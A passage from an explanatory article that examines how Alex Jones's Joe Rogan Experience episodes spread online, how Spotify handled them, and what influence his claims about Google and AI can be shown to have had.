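Rogan's live checking had a limit that had little to do with his willingness to argue. It can establish that a document exists, and sometimes that a phrase is missing from it, but it is much worse at showing that Jones has presented a warning as a confession. A producer can search a document for a phrase in a minute, but Joy's essay is more than 10,000 words long, and a reader has to follow it for some time to see that Joy is quoting Kurzweil, who is quoting the Unabomber.

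Rogan closed by saying that Jones "gets it right a lot". That is generous, because Jones makes so many claims in three hours that a listener can find plenty of correct ones without counting the wrong ones. In many of the correct ones, Jones is right that an essay or report exists, but Rogan had been asking him to prove the plot he read into it.

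## How did the episodes and clips spread, and with what effect?

Millions of people saw episodes 1255 and 1555 on YouTube, where Jones could no longer run a channel. But the best-documented clips and jokes were about aliens, Jones himself or Spotify's decision to carry him, and there is much less evidence that his claims about AI spread.

### Full episodes on YouTube

Episode 1255 passed 2.5 million views within days, according to Indian Country Today. Wakerell-Cruz reported in *Joe Rogan Experience launches on Spotify* that by 1 September 2020 it had 22 million views, plus several million audio downloads, and was the show's second most viewed episode, behind Musk's first appearance at 36 million. Episode 1555 drew over 4.2 million views in about its first 18 hours, with 207,000 likes and 8,200 dislikes, according to Know Your Meme's *Alex Jones 2020 Joe Rogan Experience Podcast Appearance*.

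View counts don't measure how many people listened to the end, and many who started episode 1255 may never have reached the short passage on Google. The likes are also ambiguous. Someone might have liked episode 1555 because they believed Jones, found Dillon funny, or enjoyed seeing Rogan ignore his critics.

YouTube's rules still allowed Jones to appear in other people's videos if those videos followed the company's guidelines, according to a spokesman cited in Bloomberg's *Spotify’s Own Employees Fret About Alex Jones Appearing on Joe Rogan Show*. Logan Paul, a YouTuber with 19 million subscribers, also had Jones on his podcast for two hours in April 2019, according to Tubefilter's *Logan Paul’s Latest Podcast Guest Is Banned Conspiracy Theorist Alex Jones* (2019).

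Jones thought the clips mattered as much as the full episode. In December 2019 he texted Rogan that he had "the best numbers ever if you total up the clips," according to the Southern Poverty Law Center. Nobody seems to have published such a total, so the claim is hard to check. Musk's numbers were much higher than Jones's when counting only full episodes.

### Clips, copied text and remixes

Rogan's show also posted short extracts on YouTube. Marijuana Moment embedded two from episode 1255, titled "The Government Is Using DMT To Talk to Aliens!!" and "Aliens Are Interdimensional". The first title presents Jones's claim as fact, although Rogan questioned it in the conversation. Another early clip, which Dexerto called viral, shows Jones insulting his own intelligence.

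No clip about Google or AI seems to have a reliable, dated view count, so it is impossible to say whether those clips did better or worse than the ones about aliens.

Internet users turned part of Jones's 2019 speech about transcendence into "copypasta", a block of text that people paste into unrelated discussions, usually as a joke. It is unclear who first typed it out or how many people have shared it.

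People were remixing Jones before he made either of these appearances. In 2017 the entertainment company Super Deluxe posted a video in which Nick Lutsko sang Jones's rants over soft acoustic guitar, in the style of the indie-folk band Bon Iver (TheWrap's *Alex Jones, Trump and Hipster Music Don’t Mix*). In December 2019 Rogan sent Jones an animated clip of their last podcast, which Jones called "avant-garde". Many people who shared this material were probably enjoying a performance, but they still spread Jones's words, and some recipients may have taken them seriously.

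After episode 1555, users made a meme out of a picture of Jones holding up his documents. Another joke had Rogan fact-checking him about gay frogs, a reference to Jones's old claim that chemicals in the water were changing frogs' sexuality. None of the examples Know Your Meme collected was about AI. The most popular tweets it recorded were about whether Jones should have been on the show. One attacking Rogan for hosting him got over 11,200 likes, and one saying Rogan was "flexing on Spotify employees" got over 9,000.

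### The episodes missing from Spotify

By 1 August 2018, Spotify had begun removing episodes of Jones's own podcast, citing its policy on hate content (Kelleher, 2018, *Spotify Yanks Some Alex Jones Podcasts*). In May 2020, Spotify signed a deal with Rogan reportedly worth $100 million. When Rogan's back catalogue arrived on the platform on 1 September, dozens of episodes were missing.

A Reddit user's list of episodes missing from Spotify, which Wakerell-Cruz reproduced, includes both of Jones's earlier appearances, 911 and 1255. The list has 46 entries, the same number that Podnews' *Censored?* gave. The Washington Times (2020) also reported that Jones's episodes were absent. Spotify users therefore could not hear Jones's 2019 account of Google there, but could still find it on YouTube.

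Spotify did not explain the gaps at the time. Political controversy cannot account for all of them, because episodes with the documentary maker Louis Theroux and the jiu-jitsu champion Rickson Gracie were also missing. In February 2022 Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, told employees that some of Rogan's episodes were absent because they broke the company's rules, but he didn't name them (The Verge's *Spotify CEO defends Joe Rogan deal in tense company town hall*). Episode 1255 may have been left out because it broke a rule, or because someone decided that Jones was too much trouble for the launch.

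Spotify pulled 71 more episodes that month over racially insensitive language after a compilation showed Rogan repeatedly using a racial slur, according to Salon's *Spotify quietly removes several Alex Jones episodes that have been mysteriously uploaded* (2022). The total removed reached 113 by 7 February (Free Speech Project's *Spotify pulls more than 110 episodes of ‘The Joe Rogan Experience’ podcast*). Later in the month, episodes of Jones's own show appeared on Spotify without explanation, and the company removed them again.

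Rogan's new, non-exclusive contract in 2024 returned the show to Apple Podcasts, but 111 episodes were still missing there, according to Radio Ink.

### Why Spotify kept episode 1555

Within a day of episode 1555's release, listeners complained that Jones had exaggerated the risks of giving children the polio vaccine and had said masks don't help stop the coronavirus (Gilblom, 2020, *Spotify draws fire over Alex Jones’s claims in Joe Rogan podcast*).

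Spotify's chief legal officer, Horacio Gutierrez, defended the episode in an email to managers that BuzzFeed News obtained. He wrote that the company would not ban particular people from being guests on other people's shows, and that this episode complied with its content policies. He also asked managers to make sure staff weren't reporting the episode merely because of something they had read online.

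Spotify's published rules banned the promotion of hatred and violence but did not say that the company removed material simply for being false. According to the Variety article *Why Joe Rogans Latest Podcast With Conspiracy-Monger Alex Jones Is OK*, the episode stayed within the rules partly because Rogan had challenged Jones several times and cited credible sources. Spotify had been less tolerant of claims about Covid-19 in May 2020, when it removed a podcast with the conspiracy theorist David Icke, as Vice pointed out.

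Some employees were unconvinced. In an internal chat channel called #ethics-club, with more than 500 members, they shared forms for reporting the episode and instructions for transcribing it to look for violations. Other employees did not think the episode broke the rules, according to Bloomberg.

The episode disappeared from Spotify late on 28 October, and for about an hour it looked as though the company had given in to pressure. The episode was back by 11:20 p.m. Eastern time, and Rogan blamed a technical problem (Mediaite's *Joe Rogan Episode Featuring Alex Jones Disappears From Spotify*).

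The next day Ek told investors that Spotify had to apply its policies evenly, regardless of internal or external pressure, because creators could otherwise go elsewhere. On the same call, his finance chief said Rogan had the top podcast in several markets, according to Business Insider. Axios' *Spotify has a Joe Rogan dilemma* (2020) predicted that Spotify would face more of these problems as its podcast business grew.

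In early 2022, Neil Young withdrew his music from Spotify over what he called Covid-19 misinformation on Rogan's show. Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, told staff that the company only licensed the show, had no creative control over it and did not approve guests in advance. He also said that exclusive shows gave Spotify leverage with partners such as Amazon, Google and Tesla. Employees objected, The Verge reported, that the company promoted the show and put its own logo on the cover art. They had a point, because a company that pays for a show and uses it to sell itself bears more responsibility for its contents than one that only accepts uploads.

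Critics paid little attention to Jones's claims about AI. They wanted action on vaccines, masks and race, and his claim about corporations turning people into silicon broke no obvious rule.

### Fact-checkers and "better speech"

Fact-checkers have repeatedly returned to Rogan's show. In a conversation published by Poynter (2022), staff at PolitiFact and its sister organisations discussed how many of its episodes they ended up checking. Reporters disagreed about how well Rogan had fact-checked Jones himself. BuzzFeed News thought he challenged Jones without much success, while Vice gave him more credit.

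Knowledge Fight follows Jones much more closely. Co-host Dan Friesen remembered Jones as "a 9/11 guy" and began watching him again before the 2016 election, when he noticed how religious and pro-Trump Jones had become. By December 2025 the podcast was popular enough to book live shows at the Aladdin Theater, according to Willamette Week's *Knowing Is Half the Battle* (2025).

Rogan has responded to the critics by saying that people should argue with Jones instead of silencing him. In late 2024, on episode 2220, he said, "The only solution to bad speech is better speech" (Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan's latest take on free speech censorship earns one-word reaction*). In 2025, he told the musician Bono (1:06:56) that bystanders to an open debate can work out who makes sense and who is "clearly a grifter", according to Sportskeeda.

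Episode 1555 is a fair test of this view because Rogan included some better speech alongside Jones's. He told Jones that he needed a "legit journalist" beside him with a laptop to slow him down. Jones replied that he wasn't trying to make things up "99% of the time".

A rebuttal works only if it reaches the people who heard the original claim. People can share a clip of Jones without Rogan's objection, and those who choose to listen to Knowledge Fight, a podcast that critiques Jones, probably distrust him already.

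There is also some evidence that bans reduce attention. In a 2021 study of Twitter's bans of Jones and two other provocateurs, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues found that people talked about all three much less after the bans, and that their supporters posted less and became less abusive. The study did not show that anyone stopped believing Jones. Rogan could reply that his show gave Jones an enormous audience only months after the 2018 bans, so they did little to keep him out of public view.

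### Jones and Rogan afterwards

Rogan has defended Jones for years. In August 2019, he called Jones the "most misunderstood guy on the planet" and said Jones had been right about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, according to The Washington Times (2019).

The comedian Doug Stanhope challenged Rogan about Jones, probably in 2022. Stanhope said Jones throws "spaghetti against the wall" and one strip happens to be right. Rogan insisted Jones was right more often than that. Stanhope then asked when comedians become responsible for misinformation, "because people do believe in us". Rogan called it a good question, but said they were just talking and it would be unwise to base a world view on what they said (Mediaite's *Comic Doug Stanhope Questions Joe Rogan on Alex Jones and Misinformation*).

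This advice is sensible, but Rogan doesn't seem to apply it to Jones. On 7 February 2024 he told the American football player Aaron Rodgers that Jones was remarkably good at predicting things, and brought up the "Alex Jones was right" meme. He said that whenever something crazy happens, he texts Jones, who sends him "all these documents" (Media Matters' *Joe Rogan and Aaron Rodgers praise Sandy Hook truther Alex Jones*). The meme has the flaw Stanhope described, because people have no reason to post it when Jones is wrong.

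Jones has been less loyal. In May 2023 he told Steve Bannon's programme that Rogan attends closed life-extension meetings where people "kind of sell this transhumanist idea" of technology that would let the wealthy live forever. He offered no evidence in the clip that Media Matters published. The remark resembles his earlier accusation that Silicon Valley was using Rogan as a "power source".

Rogan talks about AI in religious terms. In April 2024 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that it could become God (Mind Matters' *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI* (2024)). He later suggested that Jesus could return as an AI that "reads your mind, and it loves you". The Irish Times' *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* linked that remark to Silicon Valley's religious language. In 2026 Rogan told Bob Lazar, who claims to have worked on alien spacecraft, that "we're making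 a digital god" (Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*).

Rogan's idea of a machine that reads minds and has godlike powers sounds a lot like Jones's account of Google. But Rogan attributes the machine to human curiosity and a desire to innovate, not to a plot, and he can sound hopeful about it. Jones regards that hope as part of the danger. On Bannon's programme, he approvingly quoted Musk as warning against people who "worship AI Gods".

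### What influence can be shown

Rogan could have taken these ideas from many people besides Jones. Musk had warned him about AI five months before episode 1255 and has himself used the phrase "digital God". Later guests included the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2019 and, in 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes strict regulation of AI. In 2025 Rogan hosted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

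Jones's influence on Rogan is easier to see in their texts about technology and media companies. In April 2020 Jones sent Rogan an Infowars clip about Google removing a video on treating Covid-19 with ultraviolet light. Rogan replied with a screenshot of a tweet accusing CNN of helping Joe Biden's campaign cover up allegations against Biden. He said it was crazy that Google would take an episode down, and added, "They're all in on it together," according to the Southern Poverty Law Center. That remark is close to how Jones talks, but it was an offhand text about censorship, unrelated to a hive mind.

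There is much less evidence about the audience. Humorism's *The Comedians Who Love Alex Jones* argues that comedians such as Rogan carry fringe ideas into the mainstream. That is plausible, but no published study seems to have measured whether either episode changed what listeners believed about AI. A poll showing that Rogan's listeners fear AI would not show that the episodes caused the fear, since listeners may have been afraid already or heard the same warnings from scientists.

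The clearest effect was on Jones. In December 2019 he told Rogan that the show had "really helped" at a time when "they are really coming for me", and had started to turn his life around. He may have been exaggerating, because the next day he hinted that Rogan should invite him back.
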